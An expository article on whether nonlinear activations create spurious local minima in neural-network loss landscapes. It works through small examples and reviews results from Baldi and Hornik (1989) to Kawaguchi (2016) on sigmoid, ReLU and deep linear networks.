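# Do nonlinear activations add local optima to neural network training?

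## Loss, linear models and local optima

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to bring the function's outputs close to a set of examples, and the loss measures how far off they still are. Most networks also contain activations, which are fixed nonlinear functions applied between layers of weights. Without activations, a network can only compute a linear function of its input. Under mild conditions on the data, any setting of a linear network's weights that no small change can improve is also the best possible setting. Kawaguchi (2016) proved this for linear networks of any depth in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*. With activations, this property can fail. Since 1989, mathematicians have studied when it fails and whether the failures do any harm.

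### The loss as a function of the weights

*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (Wang and Ji, 2025) uses the floor area and monthly rent of six flats near Beihang University in Beijing, from 45 square metres at 4,300 yuan to 78 square metres at 6,600 yuan, and predicts rent as w × area + b. The loss measures how far the predictions are from the real rents for a given w and b. Here it is the squared-error loss, which is the average over the six flats of the squared difference between predicted and real rent. Predicting the mean rent of 5,100 yuan for every flat (w = 0, b = 5,100) gives a loss of about 1,157,000, a typical error of 1,075 yuan. The best choice, w = 82.6 and b = 228.4, reduces the loss to about 166,000 and the typical error to about 407 yuan.

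The data on the flats stay fixed and only w and b vary, so the loss is a surface over the plane of (w, b) pairs. For a network with a million weights, it is a surface over a million-dimensional space. Researchers call this surface the loss landscape.

Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce the loss. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight. At each step, the algorithm subtracts from each weight its slope times a small number called the step size, then computes the slopes again. It uses only the slopes at the current point, so it can't detect a lower valley further away. For the rents, a formula gives the best w and b directly, but neural networks have no such formula. Wang and Ji call step-by-step methods essentially the only feasible option for them.

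### Hidden layers and activations

Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation σ to the total. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and a layer whose outputs feed further neurons is a hidden layer. A layer's width is the number of neurons in it. The two activations that matter most here are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, and the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The leaky ReLU instead has a small non-zero slope for negative z.

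A network with one hidden layer computes

W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and b₁ and b₂ hold the biases. Remove σ and multiply out:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

A linear model, like the rent formula, multiplies the input by one matrix and adds a constant. Adding linear layers only lengthens the product of matrices, so a deep linear network can make no prediction that a single matrix could not, and a narrow hidden layer may prevent some predictions. However, the layers change which numbers training adjusts. Gradient descent updates W₁ and W₂ separately, and the loss as a function of these two matrices has a different shape from the loss as a function of their product.

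### Kinds of critical point

A critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. Gradient descent stops if it reaches one, whether the loss there is low or high.

A global minimum is a parameter setting with the lowest possible loss. A local minimum is a setting whose loss is no higher than that of any other setting within some distance of it. A local minimum that is not global is called spurious. Christof (2020), in *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems*, states these definitions for any function, with or without a gradient. This is useful for ReLU networks because the ReLU has a corner at zero, so the loss can have corners too. At a local maximum, no small change raises the loss. A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum, so some small changes raise the loss and others lower it.

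A local minimum is strict if every other setting nearby has a higher loss. *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) calls all other local minima flat. (Elsewhere in machine learning, a "flat minimum" is a wide valley where the loss rises slowly.) The loss of a ReLU network can have level plateaus, and by these definitions a point in the middle of one is both a flat local minimum and a flat local maximum, since no nearby point has a lower or higher loss.

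A saddle is strict if the surface has negative curvature, measured by second derivatives, in at least one direction. The function a² − b² has a strict saddle at the origin because it curves downwards in the b direction, so a small push lets gradient descent escape. A saddle with no direction of negative curvature is non-strict. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) gives the example of w³ at w = 0, where the function is flat to second order and falls on one side only at third order. In the paper's experiments with a five-layer linear network, the optimiser left quickly when started near a strict saddle, but usually stayed on a plateau for many passes through the data when started near a non-strict one.

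A function can trap descent without having any local minimum, so counting minima can miss this kind of trap. Christof's example is the one-variable function min(e^α, e^(−α) − 1), which has a ridge near α = −0.48. To the right of the ridge, the function falls towards −1. To the left, it falls towards 0, so a descent that starts there keeps moving left and never gets below 0. Other authors use the term "spurious valley" for a connected region of weight space below some loss level that contains no global minimum and can't be left without the loss rising.

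A landscape is benign if it has no spurious local minima and all its critical points other than the global minima are strict saddles. Some authors, such as Zimmermann and colleagues, require only the first condition.

### Empirical and population loss

The rent loss is an empirical loss, an average over a finite training set, which here is six flats. Someone predicting the rent of a seventh flat cares about the population loss, the average over the distribution that flats come from. Petersen and Zech call these the empirical risk and the risk.

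Theorists often prefer the population loss because they can calculate it exactly for simple input distributions. A common test case is the teacher-student setting. Zimmermann and colleagues fix a teacher network with known weights and train a student network to match it. The loss is half the squared difference between their outputs, averaged over inputs from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. If the student is at least as wide as the teacher, it can reproduce the teacher exactly, so the lowest attainable loss is zero and any local minimum with positive loss is spurious. With ordinary data, the lowest attainable loss may be unknown. A student wider than its teacher is called overparameterised. Outside this setting, the term describes a network that is wide relative to its number of training examples.

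### Two readings of the question

The question of whether activations add local optima can mean two things. Usually people want to know whether the loss gains extra local minima. Some of them ask about local *maxima* and mean the same thing, because they think of training as maximising the fit to the data. Statisticians do this routinely when they choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable. In *Lectures on Optimization*, Chewi (2026) writes one such maximum-likelihood problem, logistic regression, as the minimisation of the same quantity with its sign reversed. Christof defines a local maximum of a function f as a local minimum of −f. So a suboptimal local maximum of the fit is a spurious local minimum of the loss.

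Taken literally, though, "local maxima" are peaks in the loss itself. Whether activations add such peaks matters less for training, because gradient descent moves away from a peak unless the peak is flat, in which case the gradient is zero all around and the weights don't move.

### Why a linear model has no spurious minimum

For the rent formula the absence of spurious minima takes a few lines to prove. Start at any setting (w, b) and move in a straight line, so that after a distance t the setting is (w + tu, b + tv). If the error on a flat of area x was r, it is now r + t(ux + v). Squaring and averaging over the flats gives

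average of r² + 2t × (average of r(ux + v)) + t² × (average of (ux + v)²).

The factor multiplying t² is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, and the loss along every straight line is either a parabola that opens upwards or a constant. Suppose (w, b) is a local minimum. On any line through it, the term in t must be zero, since otherwise a small step one way or the other would lower the loss. The loss therefore stays level or rises with distance from (w, b). Every other setting lies on some straight line through (w, b), so none has a lower loss. Because the flats do not all have the same area, the loss is not constant along any line, so the minimum is unique. There is no local maximum, because the loss always follows an upward-opening parabola when b alone changes.

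A function with this shape is called convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. Chewi uses this definition to show that a smooth convex function never falls below any of its tangents. At a critical point the tangent is horizontal, so the function is never lower than its value there and the point is a global minimum. The same calculation shows that squared error for a linear model is convex for any number of inputs and outputs.

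Neural networks lose this guarantee. Multiplying two weights together is enough to make the loss non-convex, so the repeated composition with nonlinear activations, which Petersen and Zech give as the cause, is only part of it.

### Two weights, with and without a ReLU

Take one example, with input 1 and target 1, and a network with one hidden neuron, no biases and no activation. The first weight w₁ multiplies the input and the second weight w₂ multiplies the result, so the prediction is w₂w₁ and the loss is

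½(w₂w₁ − 1)².

Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, use this as their starting example. The loss is a parabola as a function of the product of the two weights, but it is not convex as a function of the weights themselves, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss 0 while the origin, halfway between them, has loss ½.

The slope with respect to w₁ is (w₂w₁ − 1)w₂, and with respect to w₂ it is (w₂w₁ − 1)w₁. Both are zero only if w₁w₂ = 1 or both weights are zero. The points with w₁w₂ = 1 form a curve with two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. All of these points are global minima with loss 0, so the loss is flat along each branch. The origin is a saddle. Moving from it to (0.1, 0.1) lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.490, and moving to (0.1, −0.1) raises it to about 0.510. The curvatures at the origin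 in these two directions are −1 and +1, so the saddle is strict.

Gradient descent works well on this surface. From (0.5, 0.5) with step size 0.5, both weights go to 0.688, then 0.869, then 0.975, and the loss falls from 0.281 to 0.001. By symmetry, a run from (−0.5, −0.5) approaches (−1, −1) just as fast. Lejay and colleagues show that, in the limit of very small steps, w₁² − w₂² never changes during training, so a run can end at the saddle only if it starts on the line w₂ = −w₁, which includes the saddle itself.

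Now put a ReLU on the hidden neuron. The prediction becomes w₂ · max(0, w₁) and the loss

½(w₂ · max(0, w₁) − 1)².

Wherever w₁ is positive nothing has changed. Wherever w₁ is negative the prediction is 0 whatever w₂ is, and the loss is ½. The whole weight plane now looks like this:

| Weights | Loss | Nearby settings | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ > 0 and w₁w₂ = 1 | 0 | equal or higher | global minimum |
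| w₁ < 0, any w₂ | ½ | all equal | flat spurious minimum and flat local maximum |
| w₁ = 0, w₂ < 0 | ½ | equal or higher | flat spurious minimum |
| w₁ = 0, w₂ > 0 | ½ | equal or lower | flat local maximum |
| w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 | ½ | some higher, some lower | saddle |

Half the plane consists of spurious minima. A run from (−0.5, −0.5), which reached a perfect fit without the activation, does not move at all. Some runs that start with a positive w₁ also fail. If w₂ is negative and larger in size than w₁, w₁ falls to zero before w₂ can turn positive, and training stops there. The linear network would continue through zero to the branch where both weights are negative, but the ReLU removes that branch. With very small steps and both starting weights drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero, five runs in eight end at loss ½.

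A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on all the data is called a dead neuron. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) describes this mechanism as a simple way to lock a network into a suboptimal solution, and *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) describes suboptimal local minima with the same cause for a classification loss.

Spurious minima can also occur where the neuron is active. *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks, Part 1* (2020) analyzes a single ReLU neuron trained on two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1. Where neither example activates the neuron, the loss is again a plateau. Where only one does, the lowest loss is ½, reached when the neuron fits that example exactly and misses the other. No small change to the weights activates the neuron on the missed example, so these settings are spurious minima too. Where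 both examples activate it, the loss can reach 0.

The spurious minima in the two-weight network disappear with a leaky ReLU, because the slope for negative w₁ is then small but not zero, and the gradient there vanishes only at a perfect fit. Dead neurons also depend on the data being finite or one-sided. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, a ReLU neuron with no bias and non-zero input weights is active on half of them. The two-weight network therefore proves that an activation can create spurious minima where the linear network had none, but it doesn't establish how general the effect is across activations, data sets and widths.

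## First results, 1989 to 2000: linear networks without local minima, sigmoid neurons with many

In the 1980s researchers trained small networks with back-propagation, which computes the gradient layer by layer. Their simulations led many of them to believe that bad local minima did little harm, but no theorem supported this belief. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved a supporting theorem for a case they could solve completely, a network with one hidden layer and no activation.

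### One hidden layer without activations

Their network has n inputs, p hidden neurons and n outputs, with p no larger than n and no biases. A matrix B holds the weights into the hidden layer and a matrix A the weights out of it, so the network predicts ABx for an input x. Let the training inputs be the columns of a matrix X and the targets the columns of Y. The loss is then

½‖Y − ABX‖²,

which is half the sum of all the squared errors. (Baldi and Hornik omit the ½, which moves no critical point.)

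With p equal to n, the product AB could equal L = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, the matrix of the ordinary least-squares fit. With fewer hidden neurons, all the predictions lie in a subspace of at most p dimensions, and training has to find a good subspace. The relevant matrix is

Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ,

which holds the squares and cross-products of the least-squares predictions. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the output space, and each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared predictions along one direction. Baldi and Hornik assume that XXᵀ is invertible and that Σ has n different positive eigenvalues. Random data satisfy both conditions with probability one, given enough examples.

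If A is fixed and has independent columns, the loss is convex in B, and the best B makes AB equal to PL, where P is the perpendicular projection onto the span of A's columns. Setting the gradient with respect to A to zero as well gives PΣ = ΣP. In the basis of its eigenvectors, Σ is diagonal with distinct entries, and only diagonal matrices commute with such a matrix, so P is also diagonal in that basis. Its diagonal entries are 0 or 1 because it is a projection, so P projects onto the span of p eigenvectors of Σ. Every critical point of this kind is therefore a least-squares fit followed by a projection onto p eigenvectors of Σ. Its loss is half the difference between the sum of the squared targets and the sum of the eigenvalues for those p eigenvectors.

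For ten outputs and five hidden neurons there are 252 ways to choose the eigenvectors, and 251 of them give saddles. Suppose a critical point keeps an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ and discards one with a larger eigenvalue μ. Tilt the kept direction slightly towards the discarded one, by adding ε times the discarded eigenvector and rescaling to length one, then refit B. The loss falls by

½ε²(μ − λ)/(1 + ε²),

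which is positive however small ε is. Changing B alone raises the loss, because with A fixed the loss is strictly convex in B. So the point is a saddle. Only the choice of the p largest eigenvalues leaves no better direction to tilt towards.

If the columns of A are dependent, some of the hidden layer's capacity is unused, and the incoming weights can change slightly without changing any prediction. Baldi and Hornik make such a change and then lower the loss with a small change to A, so these critical points are saddles too. The best product AB is thus unique, but A and B are not, because AC and C⁻¹B make the same predictions for any invertible p × p matrix C.

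### Three critical products

Suppose there are two training examples, with X the 2 × 2 identity matrix and Y = diag(3, 1), so the input (1, 0) has target (3, 0) and the input (0, 1) has target (0, 1). Then L = Y and Σ = diag(9, 1). A linear network with two hidden neurons could fit both examples exactly. With one hidden neuron, the product of the weight matrices has rank at most one. The squared targets add up to 10.

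| Product AB | Eigenvalue kept | Loss | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | ½ × 10 = 5 | saddle |
| diag(0, 1) | 1 | ½ × (10 − 1) = 4.5 | saddle |
| diag(3, 0) | 9 | ½ × (10 − 9) = 0.5 | global minimum |

At the middle point, A can be the column (0, 1) and B the row (0, 1). Tilting A with ε = 0.1 and refitting B lowers the loss from 4.5 to 4.460, while changing B to (0, 1.1) raises it to 4.505. Near the origin, the column (0.1, 0) and the row (0.1, 0) give a loss of 4.970, and reversing the sign of the row gives 5.030.

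Descent leaves some saddles more easily than others. The origin has two independent directions of negative curvature, one for each example, and the saddle at 4.5 has one. In a conference paper from the same period, Baldi concluded that saddles with lower loss are generally harder to escape because they have fewer directions of escape. Baldi and Hornik thought descent was unlikely to get stuck at a saddle in practice, because back-propagation usually updates the weights after one or a few examples, so its steps don't exactly follow the gradient of the full loss.

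They also conjectured that the landscape keeps its main features in networks with several hidden layers, which Kawaguchi later proved. For sigmoid neurons, they wrote only that a rigorous extension seemed more difficult. Other papers from the same year proved that the result does not extend to sigmoid neurons in general.

### Sigmoid neurons without a hidden layer

Sontag and Sussmann (1989), in *Back propagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima Even for Networks without Hidden Layers*, showed that the squared error of a single neuron can have spurious local minima. Researchers had assumed, by analogy with ordinary least squares, that this was impossible for networks without hidden neurons. The neuron in the example has five weights, one of which can serve as a bias, and its activation is tanh, a rescaled sigmoid with outputs between −1 and 1. All inputs and targets are 1 or −1.

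Their 125 training examples consist of 11 different vectors, all with target 1. Five vectors appear 15 times each, and the negative of each appears once. The neuron cannot output 1 on both a vector and its negative, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so the loss on each pair is lowest when the output on the common vector is (15 − 1)/16 = 0.875. Setting all five weights to about 1.354 gives this output for all five pairs. The remaining 45 examples are copies of one vector, on which the loss is low only if the sum of the weights is strongly negative. With all weights at 1.354 the sum is about 6.8, so the output on each of these 45 examples is almost 2 below the target.

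The total loss there is about 199, compared with 125 when all weights are zero and the neuron outputs 0, missing every example by 1. Yet there is a local minimum close to the compromise, because tanh is almost flat at 6.8 and the 45 badly missed examples contribute almost no slope. Most of Sontag and Sussmann's proof consists of bounds showing that this slope is too weak to remove the dip made by the other 80 examples. In a linear model, the loss on a missed example gets steeper with the size of the miss, so a local minimum like this cannot occur.

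Simpler examples exist if the inputs need not be binary. In *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed*, Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1989) obtained local minima with four two-dimensional vectors, and training reaches these minima from a large set of starting points. They also built linearly separable data, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. The squared error on these data has a single minimum, which misclassifies some examples. The perceptron, an older learning rule for neurons with a hard threshold, does separate such data.

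Sontag and Sussmann (1991) proved in *Back propagation separates where perceptrons do* that a different loss removes the spurious minima when the data are separable and the network has no hidden neurons. This threshold loss is zero when an output lies beyond its target on the correct side. Let v be a weight vector that separates the classes. Moving the weights in the direction v pushes every output towards its correct side, so it lowers the loss on every example where the loss is positive. The gradient is therefore nonzero wherever the total loss is positive. According to their 1989 paper, gradient descent reaches the minimum in finitely many steps. The argument fails without separability, and Sontag and Sussmann point out that spurious minima then exist in general even with the threshold loss.

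### One minimum per example

In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1995) asked how many local minima one neuron can have. Suppose a sigmoid neuron with one weight w and no bias is trained with squared error on positive inputs x₁, x₂, … of very different sizes, and every example has the same target σ(c) for some c > 0. The neuron fits example t perfectly if and only if w = c/xₜ, so no weight fits two examples.

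Near w = c/xₜ, the examples with much larger inputs have outputs close to 1, where the sigmoid is flat. Those with much smaller inputs have outputs close to ½ and hardly respond to a small change in w. Only example t's output changes appreciably, so the minimum in its own loss produces a local minimum in the total loss. Auer and colleagues use this to construct, by induction, n examples whose total loss has n local minima. Each step adds an example with a sufficiently large input, which creates a new minimum near zero and leaves the earlier ones in place.

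With n examples and d inputs, they place ⌊n/d⌋ examples on each coordinate axis (the brackets mean rounding down). An example on one axis involves only the weight for that axis, so the loss is a sum of d functions of one weight each, and combining one local minimum from each function gives a local minimum of the whole loss. This gives ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima, which is 25 for ten examples with two inputs and ten billion for a hundred examples with ten inputs. If the neuron has a bias, their construction gives ⌊n/2d⌋^d.

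The proof works for any loss and activation whose combination is continuous and bounded. Squared error with a ReLU is unbounded, so ReLU networks need a different proof. Auer and colleagues chose their data to produce many minima and left open whether the number also grows exponentially on natural data.

They also proved that a single neuron has no spurious minima if its activation is monotone and some weight vector w₀ fits every example exactly. Along any straight line away from w₀, each example's weighted input moves steadily in one direction, so its output never moves back towards the target and the loss never falls. A single sigmoid neuron can therefore have spurious minima only on data it cannot fit exactly.

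### A sigmoid neuron with one weight

Two examples are enough to see the effect. Give the input 10 the target 0.1 and the input 0.1 the target 0.9, and add the squared errors without the factor ½:

(σ(10w) − 0.1)² + (σ(0.1w) − 0.9)².

A perfect fit to the first example needs w = −0.22, and a perfect fit to the second needs w = 21.97. The loss has three critical points.

| w | Output for x = 10 (target 0.1) | Output for x = 0.1 (target 0.9) | Loss | Kind of point |
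|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.21 | 0.11 | 0.495 | 0.164 | global minimum |
| 0.68 | 0.999 | 0.517 | 0.955 | local maximum |
| 21.97 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | spurious minimum |

With small steps, gradient descent from w = 0 reaches the global minimum, but when it starts from w = 1, the weight climbs to 21.97 and stays there. Once w exceeds about 0.68, the output for x = 10 is so close to 1 that its error of 0.9 produces a smaller gradient than the error on the other example, which pushes w upwards. The loss peak between the two minima is a strict local maximum.

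Without the sigmoid, the model y = wx has the loss

(10w − 0.1)² + (0.1w − 0.9)² = 100.01w² − 2.18w + 0.82.

This is a single parabola, with its minimum loss of 0.808 at w ≈ 0.011. The activation adds a spurious minimum and a local maximum, but it also lowers the best attainable loss from 0.808 to 0.164. Even a training run that ends in the spurious minimum does about as well as the best linear fit.

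The sigmoid does not do this alone. For one example the slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2(ŷ − y) × ŷ(1 − ŷ) × x, where ŷ is the output, y the target and ŷ(1 − ŷ) the slope of the sigmoid. At w = 22 and x = 10 that middle factor is smaller than 10⁻⁹⁰. Now replace the squared error by the cross-entropy loss,

−y ln ŷ − (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ),

the usual choice when outputs stand for probabilities. The slope becomes (ŷ − y)x, without the vanishing factor. The second derivative is ŷ(1 − ŷ)x², which is never negative, so the loss is convex. On the same two examples it has one minimum, at w ≈ −0.22, and at w = 22 its slope of about 9 sends descent back towards it.

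Auer and colleagues showed more generally that every increasing differentiable activation has a "matching" loss that makes the single-neuron problem convex. The matching loss is cross-entropy, up to a constant, for the sigmoid and squared error for a neuron with no activation. A spurious minimum in a single neuron therefore comes from the pairing of activation and loss. The guarantee does not extend to networks with hidden layers.

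### The dispute over XOR

Researchers found it hard to determine whether hidden layers add spurious minima of their own, even for XOR, the smallest standard test. XOR equals 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1, and no single neuron can compute it. The usual network for it, written 2-2-1, has two inputs, two hidden sigmoid neurons and one sigmoid output, with nine weights and biases in all.

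Blum (1989), in *Approximation of Boolean Functions by Sigmoidal Networks*, announced a proof that the XOR loss has a continuous family of local minima with non-zero error. Lisboa and Perantonis (1991) listed the critical points and classified some as local minima, partly from simulations. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1994), in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, objected that at least one of these points, where the weights from the hidden neurons to the output are zero, is a saddle.

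Their proof concerns a smaller network with one hidden neuron and direct connections from the inputs to the output. With targets of 0.1 and 0.9, a three-dimensional family of weights fits all four examples exactly, and every other critical point is a saddle. In plots of the loss against each of the seven weights separately, one of these saddles looks like a minimum, but changing several weights together lowers the loss. They repeated the result in *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network Has Only Global Minima* (1996), and inferred that training succeeds with probability one because the saddles have zero volume. That inference needs more support, since descent can reach a set of zero volume from a region of starting weights with positive volume.

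Hamey (1998), in *XOR has no local minima*, looked for paths by which training could escape supposed minima in the 2-2-1 network, and proved that it has no local minima. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network*, described regions of local minima where one or both hidden neurons are saturated, meaning at the limit of their range, on at least two of the four input patterns. The two results are compatible because a sigmoid reaches its limits only when its weighted input is infinite. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers also proved that every finite setting has a path to zero error along which the loss always decreases. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, likewise describe the supposed minima as lying at infinite weights. Rounding in a computer can make a neuron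 saturate at a large finite weight, which explains why experiments with higher precision find fewer "local minima".

Most of the critical points that stopped earlier analysts were probably saddles. In *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, Coetzee and Stonick (1996) computed many critical points for two small test problems and found far more saddles than local minima.

Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, found a region of local minima with non-zero error in a network with three hidden neurons trained on XOR. This contradicted an accepted proof that a network with one hidden layer has no spurious minima if the layer has at least N − 1 neurons, where N is the number of training examples. XOR has four examples, so three hidden neurons should have been enough. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers traced the mistake to an unusual definition of a local minimum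 in the original proof.

### Splitting a neuron in two

Fukumizu and Amari moved from particular data sets to a general mechanism. They start from a critical point of the training loss for a network with one hidden layer, one output and smooth activation φ. They then replace one hidden neuron, with input weights u (bias included) and output weight v, by two copies. Both copies have input weights u, and their output weights are λv and (1 − λ)v, for any number λ. Together the copies contribute exactly what the single neuron did, so the wider network makes the same predictions and has the same loss.

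The larger network is also at a critical point. The slope with respect to each copy's output weight is the same sum over the examples as for the original neuron, and the slopes with respect to the copies' input weights are λ or 1 − λ times the original ones. The original slopes were all zero, so these are too. Since λ can take any value, one critical point of the smaller network becomes a line of critical points in the larger one.

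To see what kind of points they are, move the copies apart, to input weights u + (1 − λ)d and u − λd for a small vector d. The changes of first order cancel. What remains changes the loss by about

½λ(1 − λ) dᵀMd, where M = v × Σₓ ℓ′(x) φ″(u·x) xxᵀ.

The sum Σₓ runs over the training inputs, φ″ is the second derivative of the activation, and ℓ′(x) is the derivative of the loss on input x with respect to the prediction. If the loss is half the squared error, ℓ′(x) is the prediction minus the target.

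Suppose the smaller network is at a minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Fukumizu and Amari proved that if dᵀMd is positive for every nonzero d, the points with λ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest of the line consists of saddles. If dᵀMd is negative for every nonzero d, the local minima are the points with λ below 0 or above 1. If its sign depends on d, the whole line consists of saddles. The minima are spurious because the saddles on the same line have the same loss, and points next to those saddles have lower loss. The minima are also flat, because the loss stays constant as λ changes.

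With one input and no bias, M is a single number, so unless M is zero, part of the line always consists of local minima. Fukumizu and Amari checked such a case numerically. They drew 100 inputs, computed targets from 2σ(x) − σ(4x) with a little noise, and found the best network with one hidden neuron, which had input weight 0.475, output weight 0.984 and M = 1.910. They then split the neuron into two equal halves and evaluated the loss at a million random points nearby. The loss was higher at all of them.

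Minima of this kind can look like a temporary stall in training. In a second simulation, with two inputs and three hidden tanh neurons, Fukumizu and Amari started training near such a minimum and updated the weights after every example. The loss barely moved for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped suddenly. According to them, the single-example updates push the weights back and forth along the flat segment until the weights reach its end, where the saddles begin and the loss can fall again.

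The theorem holds for any smooth loss and for a wide class of sigmoid- and bell-shaped activations, and the activation enters it through φ″. In a linear network φ″ is zero, so M is zero. With one output, a single linear hidden neuron already achieves the best linear fit, and splitting it gives a line of global minima. For a ReLU, φ″ is zero except at the corner, where it does not exist, so later work on adding neurons to ReLU networks had to treat the corner separately. Fukumizu and Amari's theorem covers only networks with one output. With several outputs, the same construction still gives a line of critical points, but they are all saddles, and Fukumizu and Amari did not know whether such networks have local minima of another kind.

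## Deep linear networks, 2014 to 2020: depth alone adds no spurious minima

Small networks trained unreliably in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which is partly why many researchers turned to methods with convex losses. Researchers who later trained larger networks found that runs from different random starting weights ended at different final weights but performed about equally well. Two papers from 2014 used statistical physics to explain this, one with random functions and the other with a simplified ReLU network. In 2016 Kawaguchi took up an open problem from this work and proved Baldi and Hornik's conjecture about deep linear networks in the same paper.

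### Saddle points in high dimensions

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points, not bad local minima, are the main obstacle to training large networks. At a local minimum, the loss must not curve downwards in any direction, and the loss of a network with a million weights has a million perpendicular directions. If the curvature in each direction were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, only about one in a million critical points of a function of 20 variables would be a minimum.

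Real curvatures are not independent, so Dauphin and colleagues relied on a calculation by the physicists Bray and Dean for random Gaussian functions, a standard model of a random smooth surface. In high dimensions, almost every critical point of such a function with a loss well above the global minimum is a saddle. Critical points with higher loss have a larger share of directions that curve downwards. Nearly all local minima have a loss close to the global minimum.

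A network's loss is not a random Gaussian function, so Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). They located critical points with Newton's method, in which each step jumps to the point where a quadratic approximation of the loss has zero gradient. On 5x² − y², one Newton step from any starting point lands on the saddle at the origin, whereas gradient descent moves away from it in the y direction. As predicted, the networks' critical points had more downward directions at higher loss. Many curvatures were close to zero, so the saddles had plateaus around them, where descent is slow and can seem to have reached a minimum. The test covered only small networks and the critical points that Newton's method found, so it cannot rule out bad minima elsewhere.

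### A ReLU network as a spin glass

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, looked for a theoretical reason why the loss of a network should behave like a random function. They started from an exact formula for a ReLU network with one output and no biases. A path runs from one input to the output through one neuron in each hidden layer. Up to a constant factor, the network's output is the sum over all paths of

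In a ReLU network, each path from an input to the output contributes the input times the product of the weights along the path if every neuron on it is active, and 0 otherwise.

The activation enters only through the last factor, the path's on/off switch.

They then made several assumptions. Each switch is on at random with the same probability ρ, independent of the inputs. Each path has its own independent, normally distributed input, although in a real network many paths share one. The network needs only a small set of distinct weights, spread evenly over its connections, and the sum of their squares is fixed. Averaging over the switches replaces each one with the constant ρ, which removes the nonlinearity. The result is a random polynomial in the weights, which physicists use as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins.

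Mathematicians had already shown that in large spin glasses, local minima and saddles with few downward directions lie in a band of loss values that starts at the global minimum, while critical points above the band are almost certainly saddles with many downward directions. The model therefore has spurious minima, and their number grows exponentially with its size, but hardly any have a high loss.

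For comparison, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 neurons on MNIST digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. The rescaled final test losses varied less in wider networks. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons to 0.41 with 500. They concluded from this that searching for the global minimum of the training loss is of little use.

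The experiment only weakly supports the spin-glass model, because runs can end at similar losses for many reasons. Kawaguchi pointed out that neither the targets nor the activation appears in the model's final formula, so the loss it gives is the same whatever the network is meant to learn. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) extended the calculation to activations other than ReLU in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*. They also call the assumptions behind the original link to spin glasses very strong.

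### The theorem for deep linear networks

Kawaguchi's main theorem needs no random switches, because the network has no activations. With k weight matrices it predicts Wₖ⋯W₂W₁x, and the loss is squared error. The hidden layers can have any widths. The conditions concern only the data: XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, there are no more outputs than inputs, and the matrix Σ from Baldi and Hornik's analysis has distinct eigenvalues. Under these conditions, Kawaguchi proved four statements:

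1. The loss is neither convex nor concave.
2. Every local minimum is a global minimum.
3. Every other critical point is a saddle, so the loss has no local maxima.
4. A saddle is strict if the product Wₖ₋₁⋯W₂ of the matrices between the first and the last has rank p, where p is the width of the narrowest hidden layer.

With one hidden layer, there are no matrices between the first and the last, so the product of the intermediate matrices counts as the identity matrix. The identity has rank p, so every saddle is strict. With two or more hidden layers, non-strict saddles appear.

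The smallest network of this kind has three weights. With input 1 and target 1, its loss is

½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)².

The global minima are the settings with w₁w₂w₃ = 1. They form four separate sheets, because either none or exactly two of the weights must be negative. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) proved in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* that if the best product matrix has the highest rank the network allows, the weights that produce it form 2ᵇ separate pieces, where b is the number of hidden layers whose width equals that rank. Here b is 2. If every hidden layer is wider, b is 0 and the weights form a single connected set.

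At every other critical point, at least two of the three weights are zero and the loss is ½. All of these points except the origin are strict saddles. For example, moving from (0, 1, 0) to (0.1, 1, 0.1) lowers the loss to 0.490. At the origin all second derivatives are zero, and moving to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) lowers the loss only to 0.499.

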